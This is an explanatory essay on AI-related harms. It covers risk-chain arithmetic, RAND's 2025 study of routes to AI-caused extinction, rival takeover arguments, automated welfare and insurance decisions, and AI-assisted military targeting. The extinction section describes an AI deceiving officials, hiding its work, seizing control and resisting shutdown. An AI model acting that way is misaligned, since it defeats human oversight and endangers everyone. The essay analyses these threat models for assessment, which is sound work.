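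Treating linked steps as independent is the opposite error, and it can make harm look far too unlikely. Suppose half of all plants are so careless that an intruder always gets through steps two, three and four, and at the other half an intruder always fails these steps. Averaged over all plants, each of these steps succeeds half the time, so multiplying the averages gives 3.1 per cent again. But an intruder who gets through step two has found a careless plant and will get through the next two steps. The correct calculation is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.5, which gives 12.5 per cent, four times as much. Links can also reduce the danger, for instance when an early break-in sets off an alarm and makes the later steps harder.

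The same problem affects safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki note that safeguards may fail together if they share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption, so the number of safeguards is weak evidence of protection.

They also object to multiplying general scores for capability, autonomy and access into a single measure of danger. A zero on any one score would make the product zero, but a system with no autonomy could still help a murderer. The chain formula avoids this flaw if the analyst includes only the steps that the route requires.

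*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses such chains to estimate the risk from cyberattacks. The researchers chose representative attacks and split them into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques. They first estimated the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI, drawing on past cases, intelligence about attackers and expert review. They recorded this baseline as a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which the probability of one can depend on others, so they didn't have to treat linked steps as independent.

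The researchers then chose measurable indicators of what AI can do and estimated how much each would change the probabilities. This gave them the uplift, the difference AI makes to an attacker's chances. For one scenario they used a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates in several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. They also experimented with language models as estimators. Finally, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws values from the estimated ranges, to produce a spread of possible results instead of a single figure. This calculation is more careful than a guess about the whole danger, but it still depends on its inputs, and only one expert reviewed each baseline model.

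Researchers cannot test human extinction by experiment, so Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring narrower probabilities, such as the chances of detecting a specified dangerous behaviour in time, stopping it after detection, and recovering from a specified disruption. To use invented figures again, if monitors caught 80 per cent of attempts in time and responders stopped 75 per cent of those, 60 per cent of all attempts would be stopped and 40 per cent would get through. A useful test needs a definition of "in time", a count of false alarms, and a check that the response prevented the harm. Even then, success against today's systems may not carry over to more capable ones, and a town's recovery from a power cut is weak evidence of how the world would recover from a catastrophe.

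### RAND's extinction study

In 2025 three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, led by Vermeer, tried to work out how AI could kill everyone. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". One convincing scenario would have refuted it. They excluded disasters that left survivors, and they asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

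Vermeer's team examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering used to deliberately overheat the planet. For nuclear weapons, they considered governments giving AI a role in launch decisions, an AI deceiving the people in charge, and an AI taking control without permission. Vermeer writes that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons, although such a war would be cataclysmic.

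Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 of the world's 8.3 billion alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994 per cent. The team thought that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably come close to 100 per cent lethality, but isolated communities would shut themselves off, and an AI would have to reach them or kill them in another way. The team could not determine whether extinction was likely by this route, but wrote in its report that "we cannot rule out the possibility", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

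Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, even if AI accelerated it. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and these stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons, less than the weight of plastic the world produces each year, would be enough to make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, the report calls this a "true extinction threat" and a "potential falsification" of the hypothesis, but adds that AI's part in it is unclear. The report doesn't show how an AI would get factories to make the gases unnoticed.

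Vermeer lists four things an AI would need in order to succeed:

- It would need the objective of causing extinction.
- It would need control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade people to help and hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to keep running without human support, so that it could deal with the survivors after society collapsed.

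He writes that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The fourth requirement makes sense for a pandemic, because power stations and data centres need staff and isolated survivors would have to be found. It is less clearly needed for gases that would keep heating the planet for centuries after production stopped, and The Sociable leaves it out of the minimum capabilities it lists for geoengineering. The first requirement also depends on the method. Making hundreds of megatons of banned gases would have to be deliberate, but Bostrom's paperclip machine kills people as a side effect of pursuing another goal. RAND's findings cover three weapons, so they cannot rule out a fourth method that does not require an intent to kill.

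Combining methods would be more dangerous than using any one alone, although an attacker would need control over more systems. The report gives the example of a less lethal pathogen followed by nuclear strikes on the surviving population centres. A small, weakened population could also die out in a later natural disaster. Both possibilities make extinction easier than the separate assessments of each method suggest.

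RAND did not show that extinction is impossible, and Vermeer doesn't claim it did. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of possible causes, treats extinction as unlikely but doesn't rule it out either. Vermeer rejects a halt to AI development because people value its expected benefits, which is a judgement about priorities that the physics can't settle. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on heat-trapping chemicals, better pandemic surveillance, and AI safety research. The first three would also help against human attackers.

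The Existential Risk Observatory replied that RAND had the order of events wrong. It argues that an AI that first took power through force, bribery or manipulation could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time. Conquerors rarely need to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population.

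This objection is serious because an AI that already ruled the world would have little need for speed or secrecy, and isolated survivors would be much less of an obstacle. RAND's hypothesis covered every scenario, but the team examined attacks on people who were still free to resist. But the Observatory's route requires evidence that an AI would take over, which has its own disputed steps, and that it would have a reason to kill people who no longer pose a threat. Rotterdam shows how few deaths may be enough to make a country surrender, but not that control lasts. The occupation ended after five years, when outside armies had defeated Germany. An AI that controlled the whole world would face no outside army, but there is no historical example of that kind of rule.

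### Can anyone test a prediction without a method?

The Observatory also doubted that three researchers could foresee what something far more intelligent than themselves would do. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who previously worked on safety engineering at OpenAI, sees a danger in this kind of argument. She told CNN in a September 2026 story, also published by Scripps News, that scientific claims have to be falsifiable: "You need to be able to prove or disprove them." The story compares predictions of extinction with Elon Musk's plan to send people to Mars. Anyone can ask whether a spacecraft or lander suitable for that plan exists.

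Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, wants a "chain of physical evidence" before governments make rules. He compares making a virus to building a Lego model without instructions, because the sequence, temperature and surroundings all have to be right and one misplaced piece can ruin the result. He also points out that designs for chemical weapons are available online, yet such weapons are rare because laws and police control the supplies. That is good evidence that knowledge alone has not been enough for human attackers, but it doesn't show whether the same controls would stop an AI that could deceive suppliers or run a laboratory.

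Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book predicting that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He offers some mechanisms, including automated biological laboratories and robots that build more robots, but regards the details as secondary. He says the AI he fears "can start from almost nothing and wind up with its own nukes", or with more advanced technology. Like Bostrom's paperclip machine, it could kill people without hating them. He argues that it could make the world unliveable just by running more and more computers.

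Soares is right that failing to name a method doesn't prove that none exists. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can confidently predict defeat without predicting the moves, but that confidence comes from thousands of earlier games between strong and weak players under the same rules. No comparable record exists for superintelligent machines and humanity, and cleverness does not remove every physical limit on factories, energy or time. His argument can justify caution about declaring people safe, but it can't establish how likely the danger is. If he answers every objection by saying the machine would find another way, no evidence could count against his argument.

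Khlaaf and Xing can show that a prediction without steps gives engineers and lawmakers little to examine, but this does not make the prediction false. Sceptics also have to say what would change their minds, because "Humans will always stop it" is no easier to test than "the machine will always win". RAND's hypothesis was easier to test because RAND stated in advance what kind of scenario would refute it, although the word "conclusively" left room for argument.

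Chin observes that arguments about a sudden AI takeover typically omit how the AI would physically cause extinction. Chin had to take an example from fiction, in which a superintelligent AI makes biological weapons and builds drones. People who fear a takeover usually focus on earlier points, when developers could avoid building such a system or make sure that it shares human aims. That focus is reasonable if nobody could stop the system later, but the physical steps still matter for estimating how likely extinction is.

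Researchers can test the earlier steps in Soares's argument by measuring whether AI systems improve their successors with less human help, whether they resist shutdown in trials, and whether developers can correct them when they pursue the wrong goal. People who predict extinction could state in advance which results they expect by which date, and lower their estimate of the risk if those results don't appear. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told CNN that superintelligence is "going to happen unless we take deliberate steps to stop it." If people take such measures and superintelligence never arrives, outsiders won't be able to tell from that alone whether the precautions worked or the forecast was wrong. Dated predictions about the earlier steps would give them a better chance of telling.

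## Automated decisions about welfare, insurance and medical care

Governments and insurers have used software to make decisions about people for years, and courts and inquiries have examined some of the results, so there is evidence here of a kind that isn't yet available for forecasts about superintelligence.

A typical decision might concern a parent who receives childcare benefit. A program at the benefits office turns her application, address and tax return into a score, which may be a prediction learned from old cases or simply the difference between two numbers. Her score is above the threshold managers have chosen, so her name goes on a list for investigation. An official reads her file, or just approves the whole list, and the office stops her payments and demands money back. She can appeal if she understands the office's letter and can manage without the money until she gets an answer.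 A health insurer's decision to refuse treatment follows much the same process, starting from medical records.

Any step in this process can cause harm. The score may measure something other than what the office wants to know, or the threshold may flag mostly honest people. The official may sign without reading. An appeal may come too late to help, and many people never make one.

### A list of mostly innocent people

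Even a good program produces mostly false accusations if it looks for something rare. Suppose an office screens one million people, of whom 0.1 per cent are committing fraud. Its program correctly flags 99 per cent of fraudsters (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95 per cent of honest people (its specificity).

| | Fraudsters | Honest people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 49,950 | 50,940 |
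| Cleared | 10 | 949,050 | 949,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 50,940 flags, 990 are correct, or 1.9 per cent. Yet the program classifies 95 per cent of the million people correctly, so its seller could truthfully advertise it as 95 per cent accurate. Catching the last ten fraudsters would hardly change the list. Raising the specificity to 99.9 per cent would cut the false flags to 999, and about half of all flags would then be correct.

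An inaccurate list does limited damage if officials treat it only as a reason to investigate. If they cleared nine in ten of the honest people and none of the fraudsters, 4,995 honest people would remain on the list with the 990 fraudsters. But at half an hour per file, checking the list would take about 15 officials a full year. One official spending a second on each file would finish in 14 hours, but would accuse nearly 50,000 honest people.

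### The Dutch benefits scandal and Robodebt

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefit, began using a model to score applications for the risk of error. The model was trained on earlier applications, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, with no explanation of why the model had given them high scores.

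Parents who had made small mistakes, such as missing a signature, could then have to repay a whole year's benefit, and many ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. Software was only part of the problem, because investigators also pursued whole childminding agencies and their customers on suspicion, and judges upheld the all-or-nothing repayments for years. A better model would have flagged fewer honest parents, but those it did flag could still have fallen deep into debt over a missing signature.

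Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic, though it is often cited as an AI disaster. The government took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared the result with what the person had declared each fortnight while on benefits. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and went on benefits. Her annual income was A$26,000, which averaged to A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. People in this position had to prove that they hadn't, sometimes with payslips from years before.

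The calculation worked as designed and produced unlawful debts. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put them at at least A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found that officials had received legal advice as early as 2014 that averaging was unlawful.

### When the score measures the wrong thing

In medicine, the choice of what to predict can matter more than how accurate the prediction is. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The researchers compared the scores with the health records of about 50,000 patients at one large hospital. The score predicted future medical costs as a proxy for medical need. Less money was spent on Black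 patients than on equally sick white patients, so the model gave them lower scores. At the same score, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses. The researchers calculated that without this gap, the Black share of patients above the threshold for automatic enrolment would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that also predicted health, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent.

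The British score for allocating livers from deceased donors counts only the next five years of a patient's life, which can put younger patients at a disadvantage. Since 2018 the health service has ranked many of the adults on its waiting list by how much longer they are predicted to live within those five years with the liver on offer than without it. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 4.8 of the five years with the transplant and 3 without, while a 60-year-old would live 4.5 with it and 1 without. The older patient gains 3.5 years and the younger 1.8, so the older patient ranks higher, even if the younger would have lived another four decades with the transplant. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that patients under 40 were waiting months longer than those over 60.

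That does not make the score worse than the alternatives. The 60-year-old in the example is in much more immediate danger, and the designers' simulations had predicted that the method would save more years of life across the whole list. There are too few livers, so any rule will leave somebody without one. But people chose the five-year limit and could change it, and a patient who sees only a rank cannot easily challenge that limit.

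### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Medicare is the American government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. Many choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer provides the cover. In November 2023 patients and bereaved families sued one such insurer, UnitedHealth, over a program called nH Predict. The program compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how much nursing or rehabilitation care the patient will need after leaving hospital.

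The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out the plaintiffs' allegations that UnitedHealth used a program instead of doctors to decide on coverage, threatened to dismiss employees who departed from it, and issued new denials to patients who had won appeals. The plaintiffs also allege that denials led to worsening injuries and, in some cases, death. The court did not find that any of this happened. At that stage of a lawsuit, a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decide only whether they would justify a case.

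UnitedHealth denies the central claim. A spokesman said in 2023 that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and helps families and carers plan, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025). According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not deny it. If they can't tell whether care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, who, the company says, decide without relying on nH Predict.

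The same filing says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates for reviewing whether a patient should stay. A shorter predicted stay could therefore bring a review forward and influence a denial, even if the physician never sees the prediction. UnitedHealth says that the coordinators set the schedule by their own clinical judgement. A critical article from October 2026 in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that internal documents from naviHealth, the subsidiary that runs the program, set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. If the plaintiffs can prove that, it will be hard to describe nH Predict as just a planning aid.

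A Senate investigation cited in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But UnitedHealth adopted the nH Predict software at the same time as it brought in naviHealth, a new contractor with its own staff and procedures, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to the software.

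The often-repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90 per cent error rate" is based on the lawsuit's allegation that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, which does not establish the error rate for all denials. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. For 100,000 denials, these figures would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. If the reversals were correct, at least 180 denials were wrong, but the other 99,800 were not reviewed on appeal, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18 per cent to almost 100 per cent. People with strong cases may also be more likely to appeal, in which case the reversal rate would overstate the overall error rate.

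HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, whether or not they used AI. Patients appealed about 12 per cent of these denials and won more than 80 per cent of the appeals. That is roughly 300,000 reversals, a serious number of wrong refusals. Patients did not appeal the remaining 2.8 million or so denials, so these wider figures also don't show how many of those were wrong.

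In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth promised in its policies that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the main question is whether the company kept that promise. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, but not the source code. The court postponed deciding whether the program makes coverage decisions.

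The magistrate judge gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and estimated that the case would be ready for trial in December 2027 (Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Both dates may slip, since the court moved an expert deadline in September and told the parties to propose new dates for the rest (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). Even a win for the families might not settle whether the denials killed anyone, because the damages they seek are the excess premiums that customers paid or, alternatively, compensation for the broken contract (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026).

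Similar suits have had different results. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* let part of a suit against the insurer Humana proceed. In a suit over Cigna's PxDx program, which compared procedures with diagnoses, the plaintiffs alleged that Cigna rejected hundreds of thousands of claims without examining them individually, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports. They said its doctors signed denials in batches, at a rate of about one a second. The case ended without a trial of the allegations. Although HEALTH CARE un-covered describes Cigna as still fighting it, the docket in Georgetown Law's *Kisting Leung et al v Cigna Corporation et al* lists a joint stipulation on 12 August 2026 and an order of dismissal the next day.

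### Medicare's WISeR programme

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required doctors to ask permission before a procedure. On 1 January 2026 it began a six-year trial, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six technology companies use AI and other software to review requests for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators.

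Rising costs gave the government reason to examine some of these bills more closely. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites figures from the health research organisation KFF showing that the average cost of a skin substitute, a covering for wounds, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Skin substitutes made up 83 per cent of Medicare's spending on the services now under review. The programme excludes emergencies and treatments that would be dangerous to delay, and a licensed clinician must approve every recommendation not to pay.

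The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not end in a paid claim. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* reports that a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and that poor quality scores also reduce its pay. The effect of the appeal rule depends on how many people appeal. If 12 per cent did, as in Medicare Advantage, a company that wrongly refused 100 requests would lose payment for at most 12 of them.

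Letters released in October 2026 show that Medicare officials challenged four of the six companies within three months of the launch. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the promised three. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters, and the Ohio company's website was still not working a month after it was due to open. Officials also questioned the Washington company's pattern of denials. The New Jersey company accepted full responsibility, and the Arizona company said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical reviews.

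The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained these records by suing the government. Writing for the group, Cohen (2026) summarised an earlier batch in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* as evidence of widespread delays and denials, with reports of patient harm. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* describes a man in Washington who waited more than two months for a treatment that let him walk without pain. It also reports that only 62 per cent of requests in Texas were approved at the first attempt. The other 38 per cent will include requests with incomplete paperwork and requests for treatments Medicare shouldn't pay for, so, like the 90 per cent figure, this is not an error rate. Hanson notes that the official letters do not show how individual patients fared or whether anyone lost necessary care.

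Researchers writing in the medical journal JAMA compared the six states with the rest of the country and found that use of the affected procedures fell by about 20 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. They could not tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or useful. Critics also doubt that the clinicians are much of a safeguard, because people tend to defer to a machine's suggestion (automation bias), especially when overworked.

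In June a House committee approved a ban on funding WISeR, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the programme. A stopgap spending law that runs until 11 December 2026 left it in place.

### Deaths, and the words "death panel"

To connect a death to one of these systems, an investigator has to show that the decision was wrong, that the person went without something as a result, and that the person would otherwise probably have lived longer. Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the UnitedHealth case, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family then paid a great deal of money for nearly a year of care until he died. Because he still received the care, his death is poor evidence that the denial killed him. Other plaintiffs did go without care, but the court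 has not yet examined what happened to them.

The best-documented link to deaths comes from Robodebt. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves while facing debts under the scheme, and it was confident that there had been other such tragedies. Government figures released in 2019 showed that 2,030 people had died after receiving a Robodebt notice. Among hundreds of thousands of people, many would die over two years even without a notice, so the figure is weak evidence of the scheme's effect unless it is compared with the death rate of similar people who had no notice. Obermeyer and colleagues measured illness and enrolment in extra care, not deaths. People die waiting for livers, but a different ranking would have saved some of them and led to the deaths of others.

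"Death panel" entered American politics in 2009, when Sarah Palin claimed that Barack Obama's health reform would have bureaucrats judge whether people deserved care. The proposal behind the claim would have paid doctors for voluntary conversations about end-of-life wishes. The liver score comes closest to the phrase because it ranks people who may die, but its purpose is to save as many years of life as possible with the available organs. An insurer that refuses care to save money would be committing a more ordinary wrong. "Culling" misdescribes that too, because none of these cases contains evidence that anyone meant to kill, though a family whose relative died after a wrongful refusal may reasonably take little comfort in the distinction.

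### Are people any better?

Officials and doctors who work without software also refuse the wrong people, and their decisions can take months. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) estimated that for about 23 per cent of American disability insurance applicants, the outcome depended on which examiner assessed them. An algorithm treats identical records identically, and its owner can correct it everywhere at once, which is much easier than retraining thousands of examiners. But its mistakes can also affect far more people than one careless examiner's would. Robodebt applied the same mistake to more than 400,000 people.

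The JAMA comparison measures the effect of requiring approval, with or without AI, because doctors in the other states mostly did not have to ask permission. It therefore cannot isolate the effect of AI. A fairer test would randomly assign similar requests to clinicians who work alone or to clinicians who see a program's recommendation. Independent doctors who do not know which method produced each decision would then judge a random sample of approvals and refusals, including refusals that nobody appealed. Researchers would also need to record how long patients waited and what happened to them.

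Such a trial could measure wrongful refusals fairly quickly, but it would need far more patients to detect a change in deaths. If a system caused one extra death per thousand patients, raising the death rate from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent, researchers would need about 163,000 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, so the extra deaths could go unnoticed.

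### The rules now in force

Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises, each with safeguards. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The ruling made it harder for an organisation to avoid the rule by adding an employee who approves every automated result.

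The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of social scoring since February 2025. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's eligibility for public benefits and healthcare, or set prices for their life and health insurance. The Act will require trained people who know about automation bias to oversee these systems, but these duties are not yet in force.

The United States has no general equivalent. The Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that the state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their benefits. This applies whether a person or software proposed the cut. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, and a physician or other qualified professional must review a denial before the insurer issues it. Federal guidance adds that a predicted length of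 stay cannot by itself justify ending care. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs' denials ran from 2022 to March 2024, and most of that period came before these rules took effect. California has gone further since January 2025, requiring a licensed clinician to make any denial on medical grounds, including in private insurance. None of these rules sets a minimum time for the clinician to spend on a file.

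## AI that selects targets in war

Armies also use software to list people and places for someone to approve as targets. In war a death is often the intended result, whereas at a benefits office or an insurer it means that something went wrong. The person on the list also can't appeal. Both differences make the time a reviewer spends on each entry matter even more.

### From data to strike

The best-known American targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir built for the Pentagon, the US defence department. American forces used it in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes much of what it does. Targeting has roughly six steps:

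1. Collect data. Satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications produce more than analysts can read, and Maven combines it all in one display.
2. Identify. Software labels objects in images, such as vehicles or launchers. Other programs score people by how closely they resemble known fighters.
3. Nominate. Software proposes targets and ranks them. In Iran, Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike.
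4. Approve. A commander decides whether an attack is lawful and worthwhile. Software doesn't make this decision, but it has already influenced which targets the commander sees and in what order.
5. Strike. A crew fires a missile at coordinates, or a pilot steers a drone. Some weapons choose their own target at this point.
6. Assess. Analysts compare images from before and after the strike. Software can find the changes for them, but an image from above doesn't show who was inside a collapsed house.

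American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours in Iran, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Planners had chosen many of them long before the war, so that average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target.

Maven is decision-support software, so a person has to act on its output. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon, by contrast, as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator," in a definition that the Federation of American Scientists quotes. This includes a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, even if it contains no AI, but not a drone whose remote pilot picks the target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that whoever switches on an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

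The boundary is hard to apply in practice. The same drone may wait for approval or attack without it, depending on a setting. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement about what the term means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system itself. If a person approves every target after only a glance, there is little practical difference between the two categories.

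### Lavender

Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. The evidence came from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). *Israel’s lethal AI* (Nover) gives the figures that other outlets repeated most: 37,000 potential targets and a known error rate of 10 per cent. In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one officer described spending about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was a man, and said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp".

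The investigation also reported that once junior members of Hamas were approved as targets, the army tended to bomb them at home and accepted as many as 15 or 20 bystander deaths for each one (Fortune, 2024). The Conversation describes two related systems. Habsora proposes buildings to bomb, and Where's Daddy? alerts the army when someone on Lavender's list has returned home, often to his family.

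The army rejected this account. It said that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, which analysts then have to examine independently. It also said that it doesn't carry out strikes when it expects civilian harm to be "excessive in relation to the military advantage". The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, since officers could use a database that scores people as a list of targets. Outsiders can't tell how officers used Lavender without the army's records.

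If the reported figures are true, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were put there by mistake. The 10 per cent error rate must refer to people on the list, because Gaza had more than two million inhabitants, and wrongly marking a tenth of the innocent ones would have produced over 200,000 names. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour each, it would take nearly nine working years. Checking that a target is male would catch women the program had marked by mistake, but not male civilians.

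The limit on bystander deaths could matter far more than the error rate. If the army bombed 100 of these men at home and killed 15 bystanders each time, 1,500 bystanders would die, and ten of the 100 targets would be the wrong men. A program that made no errors would spare those ten and perhaps their families, but most of the bystanders would still die. Fifteen was reportedly a maximum, so the real average was probably lower, but people set that maximum, and better software would not change it.

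The figures don't show how many of the 37,000 the army attacked. The Philadelphia Inquirer put the Palestinian death toll in April 2024 at more than 33,000, the majority of them women and children. That leaves at most about 16,500 men, so even if all of them were on the list, most people on it were still alive, unless the count missed thousands of bodies. The 3,700 is therefore a count of people wrongly marked, and nobody has shown how many of them died. It is also unclear what counted as an error. A clerk on Hamas's payroll might count as a correct match even if the army could not lawfully attack him. The figures also don't show how often analysts would have picked the wrong man without Lavender.

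### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. At least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times. Within two weeks, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target.

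*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the opposite view from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, on land that had once belonged to the base. The base had probably been on an American target list that people had compiled over decades. Albergotti wrote that analysts missed both the new walls in satellite images and public information about the school.

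Later reports on a Pentagon inquiry mostly support him. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the record. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* adds that officials familiar with the inquiry also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. The Pentagon has not released the full investigation.

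AI could have contributed to these deaths by choosing the school, or by speeding up the campaign so much that nobody made a check that would have caught the mistake. There is no good evidence that it chose the school, and an old database entry is enough to explain the strike. It is still unclear whether speed contributed. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target, but it is not known whether anyone did this for Minab. If analysts vetted the target and still missed the school, slower software would probably not have saved the children. But the use of AI is partly responsible if commanders skipped vetting to keep up with the target list, even though the error was human.

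### Precision against volume

Supporters of AI targeting say that better information leads to fewer wrong buildings. Critics answer that an army that finds targets faster will bomb more of them. Both can be right:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × average civilian deaths per strike

Targeting software can reduce the average number of civilians killed per strike and still increase total civilian deaths if the number of strikes also rises. If the average falls from two deaths to one while the number of strikes rises from 100 to 300, civilian deaths rise from 200 to 300. With three times as many strikes, total deaths fall only if the average drops below a third of its old level. The effect on civilians also depends on what the army would have done otherwise, since the additional strikes might replace artillery fire on whole districts or shorten the war.

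There is fairly good evidence that AI increases the number of targets. The Conversation cites the +972 report that Habsora generates targets "almost automatically" and quotes a former intelligence officer who called it "a mass assassination factory". The Pentagon expects the same effect. Its revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 says AI will "increase the tempo of operations", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

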